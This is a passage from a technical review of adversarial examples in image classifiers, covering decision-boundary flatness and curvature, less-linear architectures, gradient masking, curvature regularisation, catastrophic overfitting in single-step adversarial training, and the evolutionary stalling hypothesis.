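A calculation elsewhere in their paper also suggests that the number of pieces overstates the nonlinearity. To explain a network's answer, researchers sometimes average its gradients along the line from a black image to the real one. For the three CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed an average of only 92 to 223 gradients to get within 5% of the exact result, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. So few gradients can approximate the average over thousands of pieces only if the gradients in neighbouring pieces are similar or their differences mostly cancel.

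### Predicting adversarial examples from random noise

Some theoretical work assumes that decision boundaries are flat near the data. For example, Pal and Vidal (2020) used this assumption in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* to prove that a Euclidean version of FGSM is the best possible attack in their setting. They argued that the assumption is reasonable for ReLU networks because the boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, and only images very close to a place where pieces meet violate it. These meeting places have no volume, but the region within a given distance of them does, and it could include most images if the pieces are small compared with the perturbation.

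Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether boundaries act as if they were flat. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at Euclidean distance $d$ from an image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. This part has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixels, so the error rate under noise is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

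$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, and its decision boundary is flat, the boundary is 0.23 from the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has length 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5, about 24 times that distance. A small error rate under large random noise therefore implies an adversarial example much closer to the image than the typical noisy copy. Fawzi and colleagues proved the same √n effect for linear classifiers, but researchers can check this prediction on any network.

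For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest misclassified point. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. Most of the results lay close to the prediction. They plotted the medians of groups of 50 images, which hides some of the variation. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

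Their individual examples fit the linear prediction less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network classified 0.21% of noisy copies as "frog" at σ = 0.04, and PGD found a frog example at a distance of 0.159. Ford and colleagues give the predicted distance as 0.081, which corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, but their formula gives 0.115 for the 0.21% rate. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and PGD found an example at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found an "indri" at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network should classify about 38% of the noisy copies as indris at the noise level they used. So either this photograph is also very sensitive to noise, or the boundary bends away from it.

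Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from the error rate under noise, so a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them. This supports the flat-boundary version of linearity. It doesn't show how many pieces the network has, how steady its gradient is, or why it makes errors under noise.

They also used a theorem that doesn't assume linearity. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ (below one half) of the noisy copies of an image, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this maximum, so no other shape protects noisy copies better at the same error rate, and flatness can't be what makes them vulnerable. The five networks they tested were already near the limit. To move errors further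 away, a network has to make fewer of them under noise. The theorem doesn't cover the distance from the original image to the nearest error.

The noise test needs no gradients, so it can help expose gradient masking. A defence that moved a flat boundary further from the inputs would improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, but Ford and colleagues found no such improvement in several published defences that other researchers had already broken.

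### Fifty directions to the boundary

A Gaussian test averages over random directions, so it could miss bends in the few directions that an attacker would choose. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked at those directions in CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had found 50 directions for every image.

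The table shows how many of 100 images cross the boundary when perturbed by a given Euclidean length, in the nearest direction and in the tenth.

| Length of perturbation | Normal training, nearest direction | Normal training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
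| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the normally trained network, the boundary was only somewhat farther away in the tenth direction than in the nearest one, and the distance grew fastest over the first few directions. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random combinations of the directions and found that the boundary was usually close in those directions too. They counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which could exclude up to 60% of the sampled combinations for the normally trained network, so the averages may understate the distance. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

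They are also hard to reconcile with flat boundaries. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the logits were linear, an image would have at most nine flat boundaries around it, one for each wrong class. Each step of an exact search would use up one of the independent directions these boundaries supply, so the search would find nothing more after at most nine steps.

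An inexact search could find more directions, because a slightly wrong first direction lets later ones point partly along the shortest path to the boundary. But if $k$ directions at right angles to one another all reach the same flat boundary, and the shortest distance to it is $d$, the distance along at least one of them must be $\sqrt k\,d$ or more. With 50 directions and nine wrong classes, at least six directions must lead to the same class, so at least one of those six must be at least 2.4 times as long as the shortest path. That isn't an enormous distance, so the count of 50 alone doesn't prove that the boundary bends. Measuring the bends directly gives stronger evidence.

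To do this, Paiton and colleagues took the difference between two logits, $F = f_i - f_j$, and its matrix of second derivatives, $H$. In a direction $v$ of length 1 along the boundary, the boundary's curvature has size

$$\frac{|v^\top H v|}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2}$$

Since the length of the gradient is in the denominator, a boundary can be quite flat even if $F$ curves strongly, as long as $F$ is also steep. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined at the borders. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with exponential linear units, which resemble ReLUs but bend smoothly, and found that this had little effect on accuracy. They measured curvature on these smoother networks rather than on ReLU networks.

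They measured 50 of the images in ten directions each. At every boundary point, the boundary curved around the image in some directions and away from it in others. Its average curvature was higher between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images, and it curved much more in the directions from the adversarial search than in random ones. A larger architecture gave similar results, as did MNIST, except that on MNIST the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, probably because so many MNIST pixels are already at the limit of their allowed range.

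These bends can exist in a network that passes the Gaussian test. Let $v_i$ be the distance that noise moves an image along the boundary's $i$-th direction of curvature, $\kappa_i$. The boundary is then about $\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i v_i^2$ away from where a flat boundary would be. Since the average of each $v_i^2$ is σ², the noise meets a boundary that has shifted, on average, by

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\sum_i\kappa_i$$

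For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, an average curvature of 0.01 would shift the boundary by 0.15, about two-thirds of the predicted distance of 0.23. The Gaussian test is therefore sensitive to average curvature, but it can miss strong bends in a few dozen directions if bends of the opposite sign cancel them. An attacker can therefore have many directions to choose from even when the boundary looks flat under random noise.

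### Adversarial training makes networks more linear

Two groups found that robust networks are more linear than normally trained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if networks were vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied networks trained with PGD and with DiffAI, a method that trains a network on guaranteed bounds on its outputs near each image. For the same change in the image, these networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than normally trained ones, and DiffAI had the stronger effect. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made decision boundaries flatter, especially in the directions found by the adversarial search. The training method mattered far more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images.

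A plausible reason is that PGD follows the bends in the loss to find the worst point near an image, and adversarial training then lowers the loss at that point. Sharper bends let PGD find points with higher loss, so training should tend to remove them. But Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both. For example, training might leave more ReLUs permanently on or off, which would reduce the number of pieces without making the gradient steadier.

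Of the networks that Ford and colleagues plotted in the Gaussian test, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the flat-boundary prediction. Its nearest errors were further away than its error rate under noise implied. This can happen even if the boundary has become flatter, because a more robust network needs more noise to reach a 1% error rate. Doubling σ doubles the predicted distance but quadruples the shift that a given curvature causes. PGD may also have missed some of the nearest errors.

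An adversarially trained MNIST network is a clearer exception. Ford and colleagues found that it resisted small perturbations better than a normally trained network but did no better under Gaussian noise. This would be impossible with a flat boundary, because moving a flat boundary further from an image must reduce the errors under noise. They attributed this to the network violating the linearity assumption. Adversarial training can therefore produce robustness without a flat boundary, even if it usually makes the boundary flatter.

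Given these findings, it is misleading to call a vulnerable network "too linear." The dot-product argument depends on how steep the logits are, and linearity only ensures that the slope stays the same as the input changes. Suppose two networks have exactly linear logits and a logit gap of 2 on a 784-pixel digit. In the first, the entries of the gap's gradient have an average absolute value of 0.01, so FGSM closes the gap at ε = 2/7.84, or about 0.26. In the second, the average is 0.001, and FGSM would need ε = 2.6. The second network is not vulnerable, because that is more than the entire range from blank to full ink.

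Vulnerable networks would be better described as too steep for the size of their logit gaps, and linear enough for a single gradient to reveal the steepness. This description keeps the linearity hypothesis's explanation of why FGSM works, but it gives no reason to expect that making a network less linear will protect it. It also fits the correlation in trained networks between robustness and greater linearity, which is why some researchers have tried training networks to be more linear.

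## Whether less linear networks resist attack

Goodfellow and colleagues expected less linear networks to be harder to fool, and hoped that better optimisation methods would make strongly nonlinear networks trainable. Several groups have since built strongly nonlinear networks, mostly with disappointing results. Others trained networks to be more linear, and their gains in robustness have survived stronger attacks.

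### Slope and gap

An exactly linear network can still be robust if its slope is small relative to its logit gap. If $g$ is the gap at an image and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the pixels, an attacker can close the gap once the change allowed per pixel reaches

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{g}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert_1}$$

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) worked out a case with two classes and one weight vector per class. The vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are at right angles, and the image is $w_1$. If both vectors have length 1, the gap is 1 and $\varepsilon^* = 1/\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert_1$.

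Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the two weight vectors differ in half of their entries. Each of those differences is 0.02, so they add up to 100, and ε* is 0.01. If each vector instead has 100 entries of size 0.1, at different positions from the other's, and zeros elsewhere, the differences add up to only 20, and ε* rises to 0.05. Both classifiers are exactly linear and have the same gap and the same number of inputs, but the second withstands a change five times as large. Their Euclidean margins are equal, so the gain is specific to the maximum measure. Nayebi and Ganguli found a milder version of this effect with random weights. Drawing the weights from a distribution with more extreme values raised the tolerable change, relative to the image's typical pixel value, by almost 40%.

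One way to make a network robust is to keep it linear but lower its slope relative to its gap. Another is to bend the function so that the gap levels off before it reaches zero, as the designers of less linear networks hoped to do.

### Radial basis functions and associative memories

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near learned centres. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression. They called RBF networks naturally immune to adversarial examples because the network had very low confidence in its wrong answers. But the network still got more than half of the images wrong, so its low confidence helps only if users can reject uncertain answers.

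Testing with FGSM may also have overstated the RBF network's robustness, because a single gradient can point the wrong way on a strongly curved function. Fawzi and colleagues instead searched for the smallest change that would fool each classifier. They found that an RBF classifier was much more robust than a linear one on digits but only slightly more robust on photographs.

RBF units also generalise poorly, because shifting or reshaping the object moves the image away from the learned centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to overcome this with deep RBF networks and other networks of quadratic units, but every network nonlinear enough to resist perturbation had a high error rate on its training set.

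In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) found a strongly nonlinear model that does train well. Their network learns 2,000 patterns, called memories, from MNIST. It measures the overlap between the image and each memory, sets negative overlaps to zero, raises the rest to a power $n$ and adds them up. It scores a class by comparing the total when that class is switched on with the total when it is switched off. With $n = 2$, the model is equivalent to a ReLU network. With $n = 30$, the closest memories dominate the total, because a memory with a 10% larger overlap than another adds about 17 times as much. The test error stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% for all the powers they tried.

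Krotov and Hopfield attacked each network by following its gradient until its second-ranked digit scored higher than its first. This attack succeeds by construction, so every network misclassified about 99% of its own adversarial examples. For $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, these examples looked like the original digits with faint speckles, while for $n = 30$ they looked like two digits merged into one. This suggests that the larger power gave larger margins, but the researchers judged the images by eye and reported no perturbation sizes.

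Their claim of robustness rests mainly on whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Examples made for the network with $n = 2$ also fooled the one with $n = 3$, and vice versa, but the network with $n = 30$ still classified 97% of them correctly. That protects it from attackers who only have a conventional network, but not from those who can use its own gradients.

Krotov and Hopfield also replaced the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher powers. This helped, but less than the full associative memory did, so nonlinear units can't fully explain their results. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still lists the link between the power $n$ and adversarial resistance as future work. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) cautions that robustness in these models does not imply robustness in other networks with high-degree activations.

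### Saturated units

In the branches of a real neuron, active electrical channels let only about 10 to 100 inputs add up linearly. To imitate this, Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty that pushes each unit onto a flat part of its activation function, where a sigmoid unit outputs a value near 0 or 1 and a ReLU outputs zero.

Nayebi and Ganguli never trained these networks on adversarial examples, yet under FGSM at ε = 0.25 the sigmoid network was 94.4% accurate and a convolutional network was 98.5% accurate. After ordinary training, the same architectures scored 0% and 5.6%, respectively. Longer attacks mostly failed too. For some pairs of digits, they could not find an adversarial example even after running the attack for up to 30 million steps.

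Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients FGSM used. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged.

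To restore the gradient, they made the sigmoids less steep while computing it, which hardly changed the units' outputs, and then tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the last layer. The same change would restore the gradient of the digit classifier whose last layer was multiplied by 100.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under ordinary FGSM | Accuracy under stabilised FGSM |
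|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, normal training | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, normal training | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge couldn't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way, because they had no access to the code. They also did not repeat the longer attacks, but more steps are unlikely to help an attack if the gradient it follows consists of zeros and rounding errors. In their reproduction, at least, saturation made the networks extremely nonlinear but removed almost none of the adversarial examples.

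### Tent activations

Andras Rozsa and Terrance Boult, two of the three researchers who proposed evolutionary stalling, later tested a different idea. A ReLU's output keeps growing as its input moves beyond the values it received in training, and they suspected that attackers exploit this. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, replaced the ReLU with a function that rises to a peak and falls back to zero:

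$$f(x) = \max(0,\; \delta - |x|)$$

The network learns the width δ of each tent, and a weight-decay penalty on δ keeps the tents narrow. Rozsa and Boult trained these networks on clean images only and tested them with six attacks. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network with tents averaged 73.5% accuracy over the six attacks, compared with 41.8% for the same architecture with ReLUs and adversarial training. On MNIST, the averages were 91.8% and 76.8%.

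An average over attacks is a poor measure of robustness, since an attacker can use whichever attack works best. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends trying every attack on each image and counting the most successful one. The results for individual attacks also suggest gradient masking here. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation, left the CIFAR-10 network with 83.4% accuracy even though its perturbations could be any size. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a similar result as a warning sign, because an attacker with no limit can turn every image grey. DeepFool probably got stuck, especially since another attack without a limit on individual pixels reduced the same network's accuracy to 23.7%.

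The transfer results on MNIST support the same conclusion. FGSM examples made on an ordinary network lowered the best tent network's accuracy to 73.9%, but FGSM with the tent network's own gradient lowered it only to 87.6%. An attacker who knows the gradient should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the tent network's gradient must be a poor guide to which perturbations fool it. This is plausible because a tent's slope reverses at the peak and is zero outside the tent.

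Nobody seems to have re-evaluated tent networks with attacks designed for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that a convincing claim of robustness requires such a test. Without one, it is unclear how much of tent networks' advantage is real.

### Varying weight decay and activation curvature

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity without changing the architecture. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, assuming that smaller weights make a network less linear, and attacked them with FGSM at increasing values of ε. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so Li and colleagues could not conclude that linearity caused the errors. But the curves for confidence were clearly separated, and Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes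 to high confidence in wrong answers.

But the size of the weights isn't a fair measure of linearity, because a linear function with small weights is still exactly linear. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no offsets, halving every weight divides all the logits by eight. For the image of the 3, the probability of the correct class would drop from 84% to 16%. The gap and its gradient also shrink by a factor of eight, so ε* and the decision boundary stay the same. We would therefore expect the lower confidence from smaller weights alone.

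Weight decay can still affect robustness, because it changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, it reduced the tilt of linear boundaries without making the classifiers less linear.

Li and colleagues also replaced the final linear layer with two kinds of output layer that have no linear weights. Networks with either kind kept more of their accuracy under FGSM. However, the loss function also changed. They had also chosen a weak attack to keep the differences between networks visible, and stronger attacks might have removed the advantage.

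Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, controlled nonlinearity more directly. One of their activation functions is the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$$

The activation function's second derivative has a maximum of α/4, so a larger α gives a sharper bend. Yu and colleagues combined activation functions of this kind with three methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Robustness was highest when the maximum was between about 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern was similar for both datasets and all three methods.

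This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more nonlinear units are always safer. But the experiment varies how sharply the softplus bends, not how much it bends in total, since its slope always rises from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above 10 to sharper curvature in the loss with respect to the *weights*, which they link to worse generalisation. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that gentler bends help adversarially trained networks generalise.

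### Training networks to be more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that linearity protects a network. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, FGSM at ε = 4/255 left 38.0% of images correctly classified, while 20 steps of PGD left only 0.2%. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM, which uses a single gradient, was thus almost as effective as PGD against the fine-tuned network, but far less effective than PGD against the original.

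To see how curvature could make a network easier to fool, suppose that the loss has to rise by $c$ before the image crosses the boundary. Let $G$ be the length of the loss gradient and ν the greatest upward curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image, a step of Euclidean length $r$ raises it by at most $Gr + \tfrac12\nu r^2$. The smallest successful perturbation therefore has a length of at least

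$$\frac{G}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{G^2}}-1\right)$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $G = 1$, this distance is 0.5 without curvature and 0.31 if $\nu = 4$. The distance is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found to be roughly true after fine-tuning. A loss that bends upwards brings the boundary closer, while one that levels off moves it away, so a less linear network can be either more or less robust.

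Low curvature might still have been a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced the adversarial examples with a penalty on curvature, a method they called CURE. The penalty grows with the change in the loss gradient over a short step in directions where the loss tends to curve most. On CIFAR-10, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

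They concluded that linearity is the source of the extra robustness, but the experiment doesn't fully separate linearity from slope. With two classes and an exactly linear score with weights $w$, the cross-entropy loss has a curvature of $p(1-p)\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ in the direction of $w$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The penalty therefore discourages steep logits even when the score is already linear. The ordinary training loss still falls as the logit gap grows, and together the two can raise ε*.

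Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, put slope and nonlinearity in separate terms. They measured nonlinearity by the largest error that the straight-line approximation of the loss $\ell$ makes anywhere within the allowed perturbation:

$$\gamma = \max_{\delta}\,\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\,\big|$$

No allowed perturbation δ can change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$. The loss can still climb steeply in a straight line if only γ is small. A small gradient alone isn't enough either, because the loss may be flat at the image and rise sharply nearby, as it does under gradient masking. Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore penalises both terms. They also showed that, under some approximations, a small γ limits the gradient term too, so penalising γ alone can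 be enough. But penalising both worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" compares LLR with its own versions of the other methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 gradient steps, and the strongest one targets every wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the weak attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
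|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

The stronger attack reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points for adversarial training but by only about 3 for CURE and LLR, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their results. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% accuracy under a strong attack at ε = 4/255, and it trained five times as fast as adversarial training. More recently, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalised an upper bound on a network's curvature to enlarge the distance from an input within which the network's answer provably can't change.

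### The sudden failure of single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training takes the least compute when each attack uses only one gradient step, but that works only while the loss stays close to linear. Qin and colleagues found that γ, which measures how far the loss departs from linear, was around 10 in networks trained with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 in networks trained with four or more. Training with so few steps had favored nonlinearity, because a network can resist a one-step attack by curving its loss so that the gradient points the wrong way.

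The change can be abrupt, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. In one epoch, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted FGSM. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights more often, and found that most of the fall took only 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse, while the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero. A three-step version of PGD with smaller steps did not reveal the problem either, since accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

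*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to the fixed step size. FGSM always tests the loss at the same distance from the image, so the network can learn to lower the loss only there. In a network that had collapsed after training at ε = 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply under an FGSM step of 2/255 but stayed high under a step of 6/255. If the loss rose linearly with step size, the larger step would have reduced accuracy at least as much. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the attack starts to produce a few examples with lower loss than the original images, an early sign of the same distortion.

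Local linearity also breaks down before robustness does. Teymourian and colleagues compared the loss gradient at the start of the FGSM step with the gradient at its end. In one run, the gradients began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Their method, SORA, uses this signal to adjust the size of the attack step, shortening it when the loss becomes less linear. It prevented the collapse throughout their experiments. Earlier remedies penalised nonlinearity. In 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion rewarded gradients that stay aligned within the allowed perturbation, and in 2024 another group encouraged a locally linear loss.

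Pan explains instead why training fails to reverse the collapse. He tested weights along a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the weights after the collapse. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters, so minimizing the loss did almost nothing to move the weights back. As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops on a validation set. Combined with penalties that keep the logits for clean and attacked images close together, the resets gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without a collapse. With the same penalties but no resets, half of the runs collapsed.

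The two explanations differ on what drives the network towards the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues' account implies that the distortion lowers the training loss, while Pan found no improvement in the loss after the collapse and describes the change as drift. However, Pan's comparison starts from averaged weights, which often have a lower loss than the weights they average, so it could miss a small improvement. He also found that resetting the weights does not fix plain FGSM training, because the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Random drift would not have a consistent direction, so something in plain FGSM training must be pushing the weights towards the nonlinear solution.

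## Why training slows on examples it already classifies correctly

How large a perturbation a nearly linear network withstands depends on its logit gap and on how steeply that gap falls. The linearity hypothesis is mostly about the steepness. The evolutionary stalling hypothesis uses a property of the cross-entropy loss to explain why training stops improving an image's position once the network classifies it correctly.

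### How hard each example pulls

If the correct class is $y$ and the network gives it probability $p_y$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

Training moves against the gradient, so an example pushes its correct logit up with strength $1 - p_y$ and each other logit down with strength $p_k$. The upward push is 0.90 for an example at $p_y = 0.10$, which is 90 times the 0.01 for an example at $p_y = 0.99$. For the image of the 3, the upward push on the logit for "3" is 0.16, and about 72% of the downward push on the other logits falls on "8".

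The gradient from a correctly classified example never reaches zero, but it shrinks quickly as the logit gap $g$, the correct class's logit minus the other's, grows. Suppose there are two classes and each training step updates $g$ directly. The gap then grows at a rate proportional to $1/(1+e^g)$, so once it is large, each further unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

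Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this fading hurts networks' performance. They added a bonus of $\ln(1-p_y)$ to the loss, which gives the gradient on the correct logit a magnitude of exactly 1, whatever the probability. They reported better adversarial robustness and larger margins, where "margin" means the logit gap $g$. With two classes, their loss is $-g$, so a network can keep lowering it by scaling up its logits. We should therefore expect larger gaps whether or not the decision boundary moves.

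The factor of 90 also applies to a single logit, not to the weights. The gradient for a weight depends on how strongly the logits respond to that weight, and a training step combines the gradients from a whole batch. For ninety-nine examples at $p_y$ = 0.99, the sizes of the gradients on the correct-class logits add up to 0.99, slightly more than the 0.90 from one example at $p_y$ = 0.10. Correctly classified examples can therefore still matter as a group if their gradients move the weights in the same direction.

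### The stalling argument

Rozsa and colleagues reasoned from the fading pull to adversarial examples in four steps:

1. When the network starts to classify a training image correctly, the image's pull weakens. Most of each weight update now comes from images that the network still gets wrong.
2. The image no longer pushes the nearby decision boundary away, so it stays about as close to the boundary as it was when the network first got it right.
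3. The region around the image where the network gives the same answer therefore stays narrow.
4. A small perturbation takes the image out of this region and back into a wrong class.

They offered this as an intuition and did not track individual training images to check whether their margins stop growing. The argument also applies only to training images, while most attacks target test images, which don't affect the weights. To extend it to test images, we have to assume that a test image lies close enough to similar training images to share their decision boundary.

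### Shared weights, scale and slope

The weakening pull follows directly from the formula. The claim that the boundary then stops moving does not, because all examples share the same weights. In a linear classifier with labels of 1 and −1, a training step on image $j$ changes image $i$'s score in favour of its correct class by an amount proportional to

$$(1-p_j)\;y_i\,y_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

Two images of a 3 have ink in many of the same places, so a training step on one usually helps the model classify the other. Images of a 3 and a 7 overlap too, but their labels differ, so a step on the 7 lowers the score of the 3. Training on other images can therefore keep moving the boundary near a well-classified image, either toward it or away from it. *ROBY* (2020) cites measurements in which the boundary moved closer to natural images as training went on.

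An image's pull on training grows as the model assigns less probability to its correct class. If updates from other images reduce that probability from 0.99 to 0.5, the image's pull rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which limits how far those updates can go unopposed. But the pull depends on the logit gap, not on the distance from the decision boundary, and an image with a large logit gap can still be close to the boundary.

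Scaling up the logits can lower the loss without changing any margin. Doubling the digit network's last layer, for example, cuts the loss on the 3 from 0.17 to 0.02 and the 3's pull from 0.16 to 0.02. This supports the stalling argument, because training can lower the loss while leaving margins small. It also means that a weak pull isn't evidence of a small margin, since an image far from the boundary also has a weak pull.

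For the same reason, a flat loss around an image doesn't mean the boundary is far away. An image 0.02 from a boundary, with a gap that falls by 500 per unit of distance, has a gap of 10. An image 5 from a boundary, with a gap that falls by 0.4 per unit, has a gap of 2. With two classes, their losses are 0.00005 and 0.13. The first image has a far lower and flatter loss, though it is 250 times closer to its boundary.

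Such a pair can't occur within one linear classifier, because the slope is the same everywhere. The closer an image is to the boundary, the smaller its gap and the stronger its pull. Stalling can leave an image stuck close to the boundary only if the network is unusually steep around that image. The stalling argument is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't explain this steepness.

SVMs are another counterexample to the claim that shrinking gradients are enough to cause small margins. They usually train with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any image whose score is far enough on the correct side, so those images contribute nothing to the gradient. Yet when the classes are separable, minimizing this loss together with a penalty on the size of the weights still gives the linear boundary with the widest margin.

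### Blaming the objective

Researchers had blamed training for adversarial examples before anyone proposed evolutionary stalling. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to clean adversarial MNIST digits with an autoencoder, a network trained to turn each altered digit back into the original. It corrected at least 90% of the errors, even on adversarial examples made for other networks. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network. When Gu and Rigazio attacked this combined network, they needed smaller changes than for the classifier alone, with the average distortion for a convolutional network falling from 0.095 to 0.038.

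They concluded that the training procedure and objective mattered more than the architecture, and that a network should learn flat regions around its training data. To encourage this, they proposed a contractive penalty, which penalises how strongly the output $y$ responds to the input $x$:

$$L + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2$$

Because this takes a lot of computation, they instead penalised each layer's response to the layer before it. In four small networks, the distortion needed to fool the network rose by 8% to 27%, while the test error rose by at most half a percentage point. The attack was designed to search until it succeeded, and it still fooled the networks on every image, so only the distortion is informative. The gain was modest. In one of the networks, the penalty raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.102, while training with random noise added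 to the input and all the hidden layers raised it to 0.099. Many stronger attacks have appeared since, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

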